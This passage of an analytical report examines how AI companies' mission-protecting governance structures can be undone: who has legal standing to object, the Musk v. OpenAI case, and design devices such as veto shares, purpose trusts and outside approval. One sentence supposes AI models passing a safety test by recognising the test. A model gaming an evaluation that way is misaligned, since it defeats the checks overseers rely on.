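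A final check is whether the mission's guardians must be told of a deal before the company signs it. Anthropic's pre-IPO charter entitled its trust to advance notice of some transfers of models and stock, but a competitor's job offers would not obviously have triggered it. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, signed at least one of the main contracts on 18 March and announced the deal the next day. A guardian told at the letter of intent would have had less than three weeks to act before the announcement, and one told at the signing would have had a day.

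## Who can object when a lock is undone

A guardian who learns of a plan in time still needs a legal right to oppose it. Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim "standing," and a court will dismiss a case brought without it, however badly the defendant behaved. Each layer of a mission lock has its own rules about who has standing, and most exclude the people the mission is supposed to protect.

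### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Only stockholders can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Open Casebook points out that ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum.

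| Value of the company | Minimum holding if private | Minimum holding if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |

The figures assume that every share has the same value. For a company worth a trillion dollars, listing cuts the minimum stake needed to sue by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI is still private, and at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion a plaintiff would need about $25 billion of stock. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own that much, but hardly anyone else could reach it without gathering a large group. If OpenAI lists in 2027 as planned, an employee with $2 million of shares could sue alone. An IPO makes this duty much easier to enforce, although people usually think of it as a danger to a company's mission.

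Anthropic's trust probably cannot meet the minimum shareholding required to sue, even though Anthropic is now listed. The trust owns one share out of roughly 17 billion, and that share has no claim on profits. The trustees can remove the directors they elected, but they would need other stockholders to join them in suing those directors for neglecting the mission.

A stockholder who qualifies still has a difficult case, because directors with no conflict of interest can easily meet the balancing duty. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with $500 million of shares can vote for the more profitable option and still be legally disinterested. If the plaintiffs succeed, the most useful order is an injunction that stops the decision or sends it back to the board.

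Stockholders have little financial reason to sue. Such a case is often a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. If a court awarded $1 billion to a company worth $1 trillion, someone with $2 million of stock would benefit by about $2,000. Derivative plaintiffs must also have owned stock at the time of the decision they challenge, so an advocacy group cannot buy shares afterwards and bring a derivative suit. Until 2020, the minimum holding applied only to derivative suits, under the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019). It now applies to any suit to enforce the balancing duty.

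The stock ownership minimum does not apply to a claim that the company broke its own voting rules. If a charter requires two-thirds of the votes to change the mission and the company accepts a simple majority, a stockholder with a single share can ask the court to declare the amendment invalid. Stephen Gunderson made this type of claim when he challenged The Trade Desk's move to Nevada. He lost because of the charter's wording, not because he owned too little stock. A precise voting rule is therefore easier to enforce than a broad duty to balance interests, since the court only has to check the vote count against the charter.

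### Enforcing a purpose trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take careless trustees to court, so Delaware lets the trust's founding document name an "enforcer" to do this. If the document names nobody, or the last enforcer is no longer willing or able to serve, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one. These rules are in title 12, section 3556 of the Delaware Code. The state revised the section in 2025, according to Northern Trust, so the current text differs from the version the designers of Anthropic's trust cited.

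Morley and colleagues explain that those designers gave enforcement power to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't give the percentage or the period. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose main job is to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law.

An enforcer would have to show that the trustees had broken the trust agreement or neglected its purpose. The court could then order them to do their duty or remove them. But Anthropic's enforcers are the people the trust is supposed to restrain, so they have much more reason to sue trustees who interfere too much than trustees who do nothing. When one of the trust's board seats was empty for months in 2026, only the company and its long-term stockholders had a clear right to ask a court to have it filled.

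The one way an outsider might intervene is by asking the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. Unless the trust agreement rules it out, anyone with an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest" can do this. A university laboratory that depends on a trust for its funding would probably qualify. It is much harder to show a special interest in the long-term benefit of humanity, since everyone shares it. An AI safety organisation might try, but the agreement can also give named people the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Delaware lets a trust document expand, restrict or eliminate most of the usual rules of trust law, as the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020) sets out. Anyone assessing Anthropic's lock should look for such clauses in the trust agreement it filed in October.

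The attorney general is unlikely to enforce the trust instead, because section 3556 is for trusts that may not be charitable. Anthropic's trust pursues profit alongside the mission, which makes it hard to describe as a charity.

Enforcers also matter when the parties want to change a trust without going to court. Delaware allows this by written consent, normally including the consent of the beneficiaries. For a purpose trust, the default rule instead requires every enforcer "then serving" to consent or to say in writing that they do not object. An independent enforcer could therefore veto such changes. At Anthropic, the company would hold that veto, and it is unclear whether a group of stockholders who merely qualify as enforcers would count as serving. If a trust has no serving enforcer, nobody has to consent in the beneficiaries' place.

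Under long-standing trust law, a court can also change a trust's terms when unforeseen circumstances would otherwise defeat its purpose. Trustees might request this if, for example, Class T stock stopped existing after a merger and the agreement didn't provide for it. It would be little help against a stockholder override that follows the agreement, because nobody would have breached the trust and its terms would be working as the drafters intended.

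### Attorneys general and charitable assets

Delaware and California, like most states, give their attorneys general authority over nonprofits formed or doing business there, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). Both attorneys general therefore have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. An attorney general can sue to stop a misuse of charitable assets, recover what the charity lost or remove the people responsible, without needing to own shares or to have lost money.

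For a long time, only the attorney general could object in court. Charitable property is meant to serve the public, so a public officer looked after it. Judges also worried that charities would spend their money defending themselves against anyone who disliked their decisions. Donors had no special standing because they had given their money away. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, made the traditional case to Fortune (2025). She said that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to become a for-profit company, much as parents cannot control a grown child's career.

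California began to relax the rule in 1964. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court let a minority of trustees sue to stop their college from becoming a conventional medical school. The court saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone, and it thought trustees were too few to flood charities with lawsuits. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a chair in heart and chest surgery. The donor had funded the chair on certain conditions, and the university had failed to appoint anyone qualified.

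Under *Holt*, if the OpenAI foundation's board voted to give up the foundation's control of the company, an outvoted director such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano would probably have standing to object in a California court. California law also lets a director ask a court to remove another director, a right otherwise limited to the attorney general and groups of a nonprofit's members that meet a minimum size, as OpenAI (2026) argued in a court filing.

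Members of the public have no comparable right. They can write to the attorney general, as Not For Private Gain did in 2025, but the attorney general decides whether to act. In October 2025 both attorneys general negotiated conditions instead of suing, and anyone who thought those conditions too weak could not appeal that decision.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could do what the attorneys general had declined to do. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, including office rent that he paid until September 2020. He left the board in 2018, sued in federal court in California in August 2024, and eventually listed 26 claims, ranging from fraud to antitrust violations. Breach of charitable trust mattered most for a mission lock. Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

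Musk first asked the court to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered him a faster trial instead, and wrote that if a trust did exist, fairness would on balance favour blocking the conversion.

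The judge threw out three claims Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he no longer had any role there. That left claims about his own gifts. OpenAI (2025) argued that a donor had no standing to bring those either, and that no charitable trust had ever existed.

In January 2026 the judge let the case go to trial, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* gives her reasons. Under the 1959 *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, a donor who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it. The 2012 version lets the donor sue, and the judge found that California's courts follow that version. She applied California law, although OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because the nonprofit had its headquarters, its assets and most of its activities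 in California.

OpenAI also pointed out that most of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction, but another organisation legally owns the money and donors can only advise it on where to send the money. The judge held that Musk could still sue, partly because otherwise many gifts would have no donor able to enforce their terms.

She left the question of whether Musk had attached any conditions to be decided at trial. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk had some evidence that OpenAI's leaders understood his terms. In November 2017, after they had assured him that they would keep the nonprofit structure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote privately that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

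Musk changed what he was asking the court for shortly before the trial. In January he asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. In April he asked for the money to go to the charity instead, and for the court to undo the October 2025 recapitalization, remove Brockman and Sam Altman, and supervise OpenAI's future products and fundraising. OpenAI objected that Musk was again suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. Donor lawsuits are an awkward way to enforce a mission lock because donors have the clearest standing when they ask for something for themselves, while the lock requires a remedy that benefits the charity.

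The three-week trial covered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

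The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would have difficulty with the appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk learned something.

### What the verdict settled

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. OpenAI won the case without a ruling that its restructuring was lawful.

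The January order is more useful to future donors than the verdict because it supports the view that someone who gives money to a California charity on specific conditions can sue if the charity breaks them. But it is one trial judge's reading of state law, and other courts do not have to follow it. It also helps only donors who can prove their conditions, which in practice means getting them in writing at the time of the gift.

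The time limit on Musk's claim started when he knew, or should have known, what was going on, so real secrecy would have given him more time to sue. His complaint that the ruling lets people loot a charity if they can keep quiet about it for a few years, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is therefore mostly wrong. OpenAI had not been very quiet either. Altman sent Musk the terms of the planned for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk himself wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

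Musk had a better argument about gradual change. OpenAI told him it had created a capped-profit company, but no evidence suggests that Altman told him the cap was above $250 billion, or that the nonprofit had moved all its employees and almost all its intellectual property into the new company. Musk said he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. A donor may be unable to prove a breach after the first small step, and may be too late to sue by the time the breach is obvious. Delaware's courts usually apply a similar three-year period to claims against directors, so the same problem can arise when a company weakens its lock in stages.

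The *Musk* verdict does not make every challenge to OpenAI too late. The company completed its recapitalization in October 2025, less than three years ago, so another donor who can prove they attached conditions to their gift might still object to it. However, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it, which would count heavily in OpenAI's favour.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's mission. That seems right, since Musk had unusual resources, personal knowledge of OpenAI's founding and an early warning of its plans, and the court still never reached the question he wanted answered. He also owned a competitor, which made it easy to doubt his motives. But his lawsuit revealed private notes and the size of the profit cap, which outsiders probably would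 not have seen otherwise.

### Comparing the objectors

An objector who acts before a deal closes has a much better chance than one who acts afterwards. OpenAI's recapitalization had been in effect for six months by the time of Musk's trial. OpenAI argued that undoing it would disrupt things for everyone who had since relied on it, an argument courts take seriously.

| Objector | Independence | Access to information | Speed |
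|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders who meet the minimum | Low on money, since they may profit from the change | Public filings and some internal records on request | A court can act in days or weeks if they sue before the vote |
| Anthropic's trustees | Moderate; they consult the company on new trustees | A contractual right to information, with exceptions | They can replace directors without going to court |
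| Enforcers of Anthropic's trust | The company has none, and its stockholders have little | Excellent for the company, weaker for stockholders | They must go to the Court of Chancery |
| An outvoted director of the OpenAI Foundation | Depends on the person; the other directors may not reappoint them | Board papers and meetings | They can sue as soon as they learn of the plan |
| An attorney general | High, though the office is elected and has many other duties | Can demand documents; OpenAI must give California notice of some changes | Delaware's review of OpenAI took about a year |
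| A donor | Varies; Musk owned a competitor | Poor until a lawsuit forces disclosure | Musk waited 21 months for a verdict |

Every possible objector has a weakness. The attorney general is the most independent and can force a company to hand over documents, but may take a year to act on a change that a board could approve in an afternoon. The trustees are quicker if they already have directors on the board who will listen to them. An outvoted foundation director may be the most underrated objector, because they have inside knowledge and can go to court without persuading a majority. They would still need money for lawyers and the courage to sue colleagues.

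The trustees might also have trouble paying for a lawsuit, because Anthropic can refuse them clearly excessive resources and might well decide that money to sue Anthropic is clearly excessive.

### Changes that no outsider could challenge

Many of the ways to undo a lock leave everyone outside the company without a claim. "Outside" here means anyone who is not a director, manager, stockholder or trustee. The main examples are these:

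- Stockholders vote by the correct procedure to delete or reword a PBC's purpose. When xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024, its purpose had covered the whole of society and the environment, but nobody could have sued on their behalf.
- Stockholders override Anthropic's trust under the terms of the trust agreement, or the trustees agree to weaken it.
- The trustees leave a board seat empty or fill it with someone who never disagrees with management. An outsider could at most ask the court for a new enforcer, if the trust agreement allows it.
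- A board relaxes a safety policy that is not in the charter or in a contract with somebody else.
- The company's researchers resign and join a competitor.

An investor who bought shares because of false statements about a lock may be able to sue for fraud, and a regulator may punish the company for misleading the public. These cases can be expensive for the company, but they usually end in a payment rather than restoring the lock.

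A nonprofit's control is the only layer with an outside objector, the attorney general, whose job is to protect the public. However, the list of changes that OpenAI must report to California in advance does not mention the private contract behind the safety committee's approval right. If the foundation and the company agreed to weaken that contract, the attorney general could object but might not hear about it for months.

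## Designs that close each route

Outsiders can rarely reverse a change to a mission lock, so drafters have to prevent it. They have seven main devices for this, and they often combine them because each closes some routes and leaves others open.

### Consent rights and veto shares

The simplest device is a charter clause that forbids any change to the guardian's rights without the guardian's written consent. Delaware's class vote gives the holder of a special share similar protection, but an express clause can also cover mergers and conversions. The clause stops stockholders from abolishing the guardian, but it does not protect the purpose clause. The company can also weaken the guardian without changing its formal rights, for example by adding seats to the board or refusing to pay the guardian's lawyers.

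A veto share extends the consent requirement to the company's own decisions. A well-drafted one covers changes to the purpose clause, mergers, conversions, moves to another state and sales of the main assets. The holder can only refuse. A trust with a veto share can stop Quillon, the fictional AI developer, from deleting its mission, but it would need the right to elect directors to make Quillon spend money on safety or dismiss a chief executive who ignores it.

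Directors are more likely to side with a guardian against a sale if the law lets them turn down the highest bid. When control of an ordinary Delaware company is for sale, its directors must normally seek the best price for stockholders. In a 2026 case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation (PBC), the Court of Chancery considered for the first time how this duty fits with a PBC's balancing duty. It exempted the directors from having to seek the best price, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). A PBC's board should therefore be able to choose a lower bid from a buyer who will keep the mission.

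### Thresholds that protect themselves and rise

A supermajority rule does not need a guardian, because Delaware law already prevents a smaller vote from repealing a charter's supermajority requirement. The charter can also raise the required vote over time, so that founders can fix early mistakes fairly easily and commit themselves more firmly later.

Suppose the hostile fund Tarn holds 60 percent of Quillon's votes. It needs 17 percent of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, 37.5 percent to reach three-quarters, and 62.5 percent to reach 85 percent. The supermajority rule has to cover mergers, conversions and new voting shares as well as amendments, or Tarn will use one of those instead.

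A scheduled rise also gives opponents a deadline. If Quillon's threshold goes from two-thirds to 85 percent in June, Tarn will try to undo the lock in May. If the rise depends on an event that management controls, such as a board finding that the company has raised enough money, management can delay the rise. Anthropic's old charter dealt with this by adding a fixed date by which the rise would happen anyway.

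A high threshold also blocks good changes. Where turnout is low, it can prevent even the correction of an obvious drafting error.

### A foundation with most of the votes

Foundations own several of Denmark's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Mærsk and Lego, according to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025). Under the Danish law on commercial foundations (*Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, Retsinformation), the founder gives up the assets irrevocably and nobody outside the foundation can own them. The board may pursue only the foundation's purpose and interests.

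The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has 28.1 percent of the shares and 77.3 percent of the votes, according to Novo Holdings. The percentages differ because the foundation's A shares carry ten votes each and the listed B shares carry one. The foundation says its charter requires it to keep a majority of the votes through A shares. The charter also forbids it to sell those shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

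This structure is very hard to dilute. If a foundation holds ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the foundation keeps its voting majority as long as it owns more than one-eleventh of the company, a little over 9 percent. Novo Nordisk's A shares make up 24 percent of its share capital. The company could issue new B shares equal to more than one and a half times its present share capital before the A shares lost their majority.

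The foundation can block any amendment to the company's articles, but it still cannot pass one alone. According to Novo Nordisk, an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented. If every share were represented, investors holding about 54 percent of the other shares would have to vote with the foundation.

A foundation with a voting majority closes every route that needs a stockholder vote, but only while it wants those routes closed, so its own purpose matters a great deal. One of the Novo foundation's duties is to provide a stable basis for its companies' commercial and research work, which does more to prevent a takeover than to protect the public from what the companies do. The same people may also run both bodies. Lars Rebien Sørensen chaired both the foundation and Novo Nordisk in March 2026, according to slides from his talk (Sørensen, 2026).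 Danish law generally bars the foundation's chair from being an executive of a subsidiary, but not from chairing its board.

This model is rare in the United States, partly because a 1969 law put a stiff tax on foundations that owned more than 20 percent of a company. A 2018 law made an exception under specific conditions, according to Carleton University. The 20 percent limit applies only to private foundations, so it does not affect OpenAI's foundation.

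### Consent by an outside authority

Denmark also supervises the foundations themselves, which is more unusual. A foundation's board can propose a change to its charter, but the Danish Business Authority decides whether to allow it. If the change affects the foundation's purpose or its rules on giving money away, the Department of Civil Affairs must also agree. These rules apply even if the charter gives the board a right to amend it, so a founder cannot use the charter to avoid them.

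The foundation's board also needs the authority's consent for any extraordinary transaction that might prevent the foundation from following its charter or threaten its existence. The authority can remove board members who have proved unfit. If nobody appoints a board member as the charter requires, the authority does. No authority could do this for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when one of its board seats sat empty for months in 2026. Executives of a Danish foundation's subsidiaries may not choose members of the foundation's board.

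Outside consent is the only one of the seven devices that deals directly with a guardian who wants to stop protecting the mission. Trustees who hold a veto share can agree to cancel it, and a foundation with a majority can vote to drop the mission. In Denmark, they would first have to convince two public bodies.

But the authority supervises the foundation rather than the company, so it would probably never see a technology licence or a wave of resignations at a subsidiary. Its officials may also know little about AI. A government that wants an AI developer's help with weapons would have a conflict of interest in protecting that developer's safety mission.

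No American agency has quite this role. California's memorandum with OpenAI gives the attorney general notice of certain changes but no formal power to refuse them. But a Delaware charter can make a change depend on the decision of a named outsider, such as a university or a panel of retired judges. The outsider has to accept the job and might later resign or cease to exist, so the charter should name successors.

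### A purpose trust with all the votes: Patagonia

In 2022 Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away the outdoor clothing company. All the voting stock, 2 percent of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 percent, which is nonvoting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's surplus profits on environmental causes, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022).

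Patagonia says the trust can approve or refuse new directors and changes to the charter, including the company's purpose. The trust can also remove the chief executive if the board fails to, and it can never sell its stock, according to The Fashion Law's *Patagonia’s Founder Gives Up Ownership in $3 Billion Climate-Focused Move*. A hostile buyer therefore cannot buy control. If Quillon had this structure, Tarn could buy every share on the market and still gain no general votes.

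The trust has no financial incentive to drift from its purpose, as Jeff Beer of Fast Company said in a comment quoted by The Fashion Law, but people also drift for other reasons. Beer saw no structural opportunity for drift either, but the Chouinard family elects and oversees the trust's leaders and sits on the company's board, Fortune (2022) reported. If a later generation of the family came to see the mission differently, no other stockholder could outvote the trust. In Denmark, a founder's family would need the authority's permission to make up most of a foundation's board.

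The Race to the Bottom points out that most states' purpose-trust laws also provide little guidance on governing a trust that controls a business. The trust document therefore has to settle who chooses the trustees, who can remove them and who can sue, and a weak clause on any of these affects every vote in the company.

### Contracts: Ben & Jerry's

A company can also promise its guardian certain rights by contract. The best-known example is Unilever's 2000 purchase of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The merger agreement, which a co-founder filed in court with Cohen (2022), *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, created an 11-seat board with seven independent directors who nominated their own successors. Unilever's subsidiary owned all the stock, but it had to elect the independent directors' nominees and could remove an independent director only if most of them asked it to.

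The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and could block products or marketing that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, appointed the chief executive after consulting the board, and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

The arrangement lasted about two decades. Relations broke down after Ben & Jerry's resolved in 2021 to end its sales in the occupied West Bank, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The board later accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and Donald Trump, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which inherited the dispute.

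By 1 January 2026 Ben & Jerry's had no independent directors. Magnum says that it did not remove them and that they had become ineligible to serve. Some had exceeded a term limit and others had broken company policy, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). The original agreement made people ineligible for only a few specific acts, such as publicly disparaging the parent company. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the new rules included a retroactive nine-year term limit, which ended the service of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal.

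The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, also depended on the owner's money. The agreement guaranteed company donations of $1.1 million a year for ten years, adjusted for inflation and sales. After that, the payments could stop if Unilever reasonably found the foundation's activities unacceptable. The foundation joined the directors' lawsuit after Magnum stopped funding it (The Spokesman-Review, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In July 2026 the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

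On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement's plain meaning did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments. Days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen calls the appointments improper, but the company maintains that they follow the merger agreement.

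Magnum reasonably argues that term limits are ordinary good governance, since a board that picks its own successors forever is accountable to nobody. But the owner should not be able to set those limits during a dispute with the board. A contract for an AI company's guardian should fix the eligibility rules at the start, give the guardian its own right to sue, and put its funding outside the company's control.

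### Moelis and section 122(18)

For a time it was unclear whether Delaware allowed this kind of contract. When Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, he had 96.8 percent of the votes, and a separate agreement required the board to get his approval for major decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund that had bought stock in 2014 sued in March 2023.

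In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that parts of the agreement were invalid because they interfered with the board's power to manage the company, as DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains. The same reasoning threatened mission locks, because a contract that requires a board to get a trust's consent before a merger restricts the board similarly.

Delaware's legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), in force since August 2024. It lets a company contract with its current or prospective stockholders over how it will use its powers. The company can agree not to take certain actions, or to take them only with a named person's consent. It must get something in return, but the board decides how much is enough.

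In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the fund had waited too long to sue. The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid or address the substance of the new section, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). Morris James explains that the delay mattered because the fund had not shown that the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. The agreement was therefore at worst voidable, and a challenge to a voidable act can come too late.

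The statute now supports guardians' contracts, and Cooley (2026) expects the ruling to make challenges to them harder in practice. A contract that is several years old may be quite safe. OpenAI's foundation, whose safety committee relies on a contract with the company, benefits from these changes as a stockholder.

The section covers only contracts with stockholders, though, so a guardian needs at least one share. Directors keep their fiduciary duties when they sign or perform the contract. A contract term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter, so a company might amend its charter to contradict the contract, and the guardian would have to get a court order before the amendment took effect. The guardian's consent right should therefore be in both the charter and the contract.

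A contract has one advantage over a charter, because the surviving company in a merger takes on the contract. The contract should state that the guardian's rights continue even if the merger cancels the guardian's share.

### Which device closes which route

The matrix assumes competent drafting and a guardian for each device that needs one. It leaves out staff departures, which none of the devices can prevent.

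| Device | Abolishing the guardian by vote | Changing the purpose | Merger or move | Asset sale or licence | Guardian gives up its rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian's consent to changes in its rights | Closed | Open | Closed if the clause names it | Open | Open |
| Veto share | Closed | Closed | Closed if listed | Closed if listed | Open |
| High or rising threshold | Harder | Harder | Harder if covered | Harder if covered | Open |
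| Foundation with a voting majority | Closed | Foundation decides | Foundation decides | Foundation votes on the largest sales only | Open, unless its charter forbids it |
| Purpose trust with all voting stock | Closed | Trust decides | Trust decides | Trust votes on the largest sales only | Open, unless its terms forbid it |
| Consent by an outside authority | Closed if listed | Closed if listed | Closed if listed | Usually open | Closed if listed |
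| Contract with the guardian | Closed if the charter matches | Closed if the charter matches | Closed if listed | Closed if listed | Open |

The last column is the weakest because most of these devices protect the guardian from other people and depend on the guardian staying loyal. Only outside consent deals with a disloyal guardian, and it does little about licences, so a lock needs at least two devices.

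### A model lock for Quillon

Suppose Quillon could start again. Its guardian is a purpose trust with one special share, and an independent panel acts as the outside approver. The same terms appear in the charter, the trust agreement and a contract between Quillon and the trust, so that nobody can use a looser document to get around a stricter one. In plain words:

1. Quillon exists to develop advanced AI without causing large-scale harm. On safety decisions, its directors consider only that purpose.
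2. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. Quillon cannot change the number of seats without the trust's consent.
3. Except under rule 8, Quillon needs the trust's consent to change its purpose, this lock or the trust's share, whether by amendment, merger, conversion or any other means.
4. Quillon needs the same consent to issue new voting stock, to sell, pledge or exclusively license its main models, or to give an outsider a copy of their weights.
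5. Quillon tells the trust about any such plan 60 days before its board votes, and pays the trust's costs five years in advance.
6. Trustees choose their successors, and each serves a single six-year term. Quillon has no say in who is eligible.
7. If a trustee's place or one of the trust's board seats stays empty for 90 days, the panel fills it. The trustees need the panel's approval to give up their share or to agree to a change of purpose.
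8. Stockholders can change the lock without the trustees if the panel agrees and two-thirds of all outstanding votes favour the change twice, at least a year apart. Quillon publishes the wording and its reasons before each vote.
9. Two named enforcers, both independent of Quillon, can sue the company or the trustees at Quillon's expense.

Tarn buys 60 percent of the votes and tries to remove the mission. Rule 3 blocks a charter amendment, a merger into a shell company, and a move to Nevada. Rule 4 prevents Tarn from issuing new voting stock to an ally, and rule 2 prevents it from outnumbering the trust's directors. Tarn could use rule 8, but it would need a sixth of the other stockholders' votes twice, as well as the panel's agreement.

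Tarn then turns to the trustees. It cannot cut off their funding for at least five years, and it cannot disqualify them as Magnum did the directors of Ben & Jerry's. It might persuade them that the mission is out of date, or offer them good jobs after their terms end, but the trustees would still have to convince the panel. If Tarn wins over both the trustees and the panel, the lock fails. Only the enforcers are left, and they have nothing to enforce if everyone has followed the rules.

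The assets are harder to protect. Rule 4 stops Quillon from selling its models or handing over their weights, but it can still sell access to them over the internet on terms that make one customer very powerful. If Quillon runs out of money, a bankruptcy court can sell the models without asking stockholders, and the buyer does not have to accept the mission. The trust should therefore monitor the company's debts as closely as its charter.

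The lock cannot stop the researchers from leaving. If Tarn sets up a new company and offers them twice the pay, they can leave within a month. Quillon could make some of their shares depend on staying, but that would also discourage people from resigning in protest. The best defence is probably to keep Quillon a place where they want to work.

The trustees could also appoint four directors who never question management, which would break none of these rules. The enforcers could sue, but a court would hesitate to rule that appointing agreeable directors is a breach.

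### Should one route stay open?

Rule 8 weakens the lock, and a stricter drafter would omit it, but it provides a way to correct founders' mistakes. Suppose Quillon's charter had required every model to pass a particular safety test, and researchers later found that models could pass by recognising the test. Without rule 8, captured or stubborn trustees could keep that requirement forever. The designers of Anthropic's trust gave a similar reason for their stockholder failsafe.

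The Danish system also has exits. The authorities can change a clause in a foundation's charter that is unworkable or clearly unsuitable. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, it can even give up control of Novo Nordisk in a merger or a sale of new shares if its board thinks this is necessary to keep the business competitive. The foundation would need the authority's consent and would still have to try to keep material influence over the company.

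The argument against allowing any exit is that the wrong people will use it. A safety mission costs the most when ignoring it would make a great deal of money, which is also when stockholders will find it easiest to believe, perhaps sincerely, that the mission is obsolete. A drafter therefore wants an exit that lets a company correct mistakes but not abandon the mission for profit, and the usual safeguards differ in how well they achieve this.

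Requiring public notice is the least burdensome design. It would have exposed xAI's loss of benefit status a year earlier. But notice helps only if someone who hears about the plan can stop it. Allbirds gave seven weeks' notice, and its amendment still passed easily.

A delay before a change to the mission lock takes effect gives objectors time to organise and lets temporary enthusiasm fade. It works only if the company has to follow the old rules in the meantime. A year's delay could also keep a harmful clause in force, and a year is a long time in AI. An exception for emergencies would help, but companies in a hurry would claim emergencies to avoid the delay.

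Requiring two votes a year apart protects against temporary majorities. If a panic gives a bad proposal a one-in-four chance of passing each vote, and the votes are independent, it has a one-in-sixteen chance of passing both. But the votes are not independent when the same person holds most of the shares. A controller with 70 percent would win both, so this safeguard suits a widely held company much better than a founder-controlled one like Anthropic.

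Only outside approval checks whether the change is a good idea. The outside panel can ask for evidence that the safety test no longer works, and can refuse if the company's real complaint is the test's cost. The panel might still be slow, badly informed or too close to the company. Notice and delay are most useful for supporting the panel, because they give critics time to tell it what the company left out. If a drafter could keep only one safeguard, it should probably be outside approval. At a company with a controlling holder, the second vote should probably be the first one dropped.

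The lock's terms also have to state what happens if the panel never answers. Treating silence as refusal is safer, because a company could otherwise win approval by overwhelming a part-time panel with paperwork. But a panel that has stopped functioning would then make the lock permanent, so the terms also need a right to ask a court to replace the panel's members after six months.

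## What each closure costs when the company raises money

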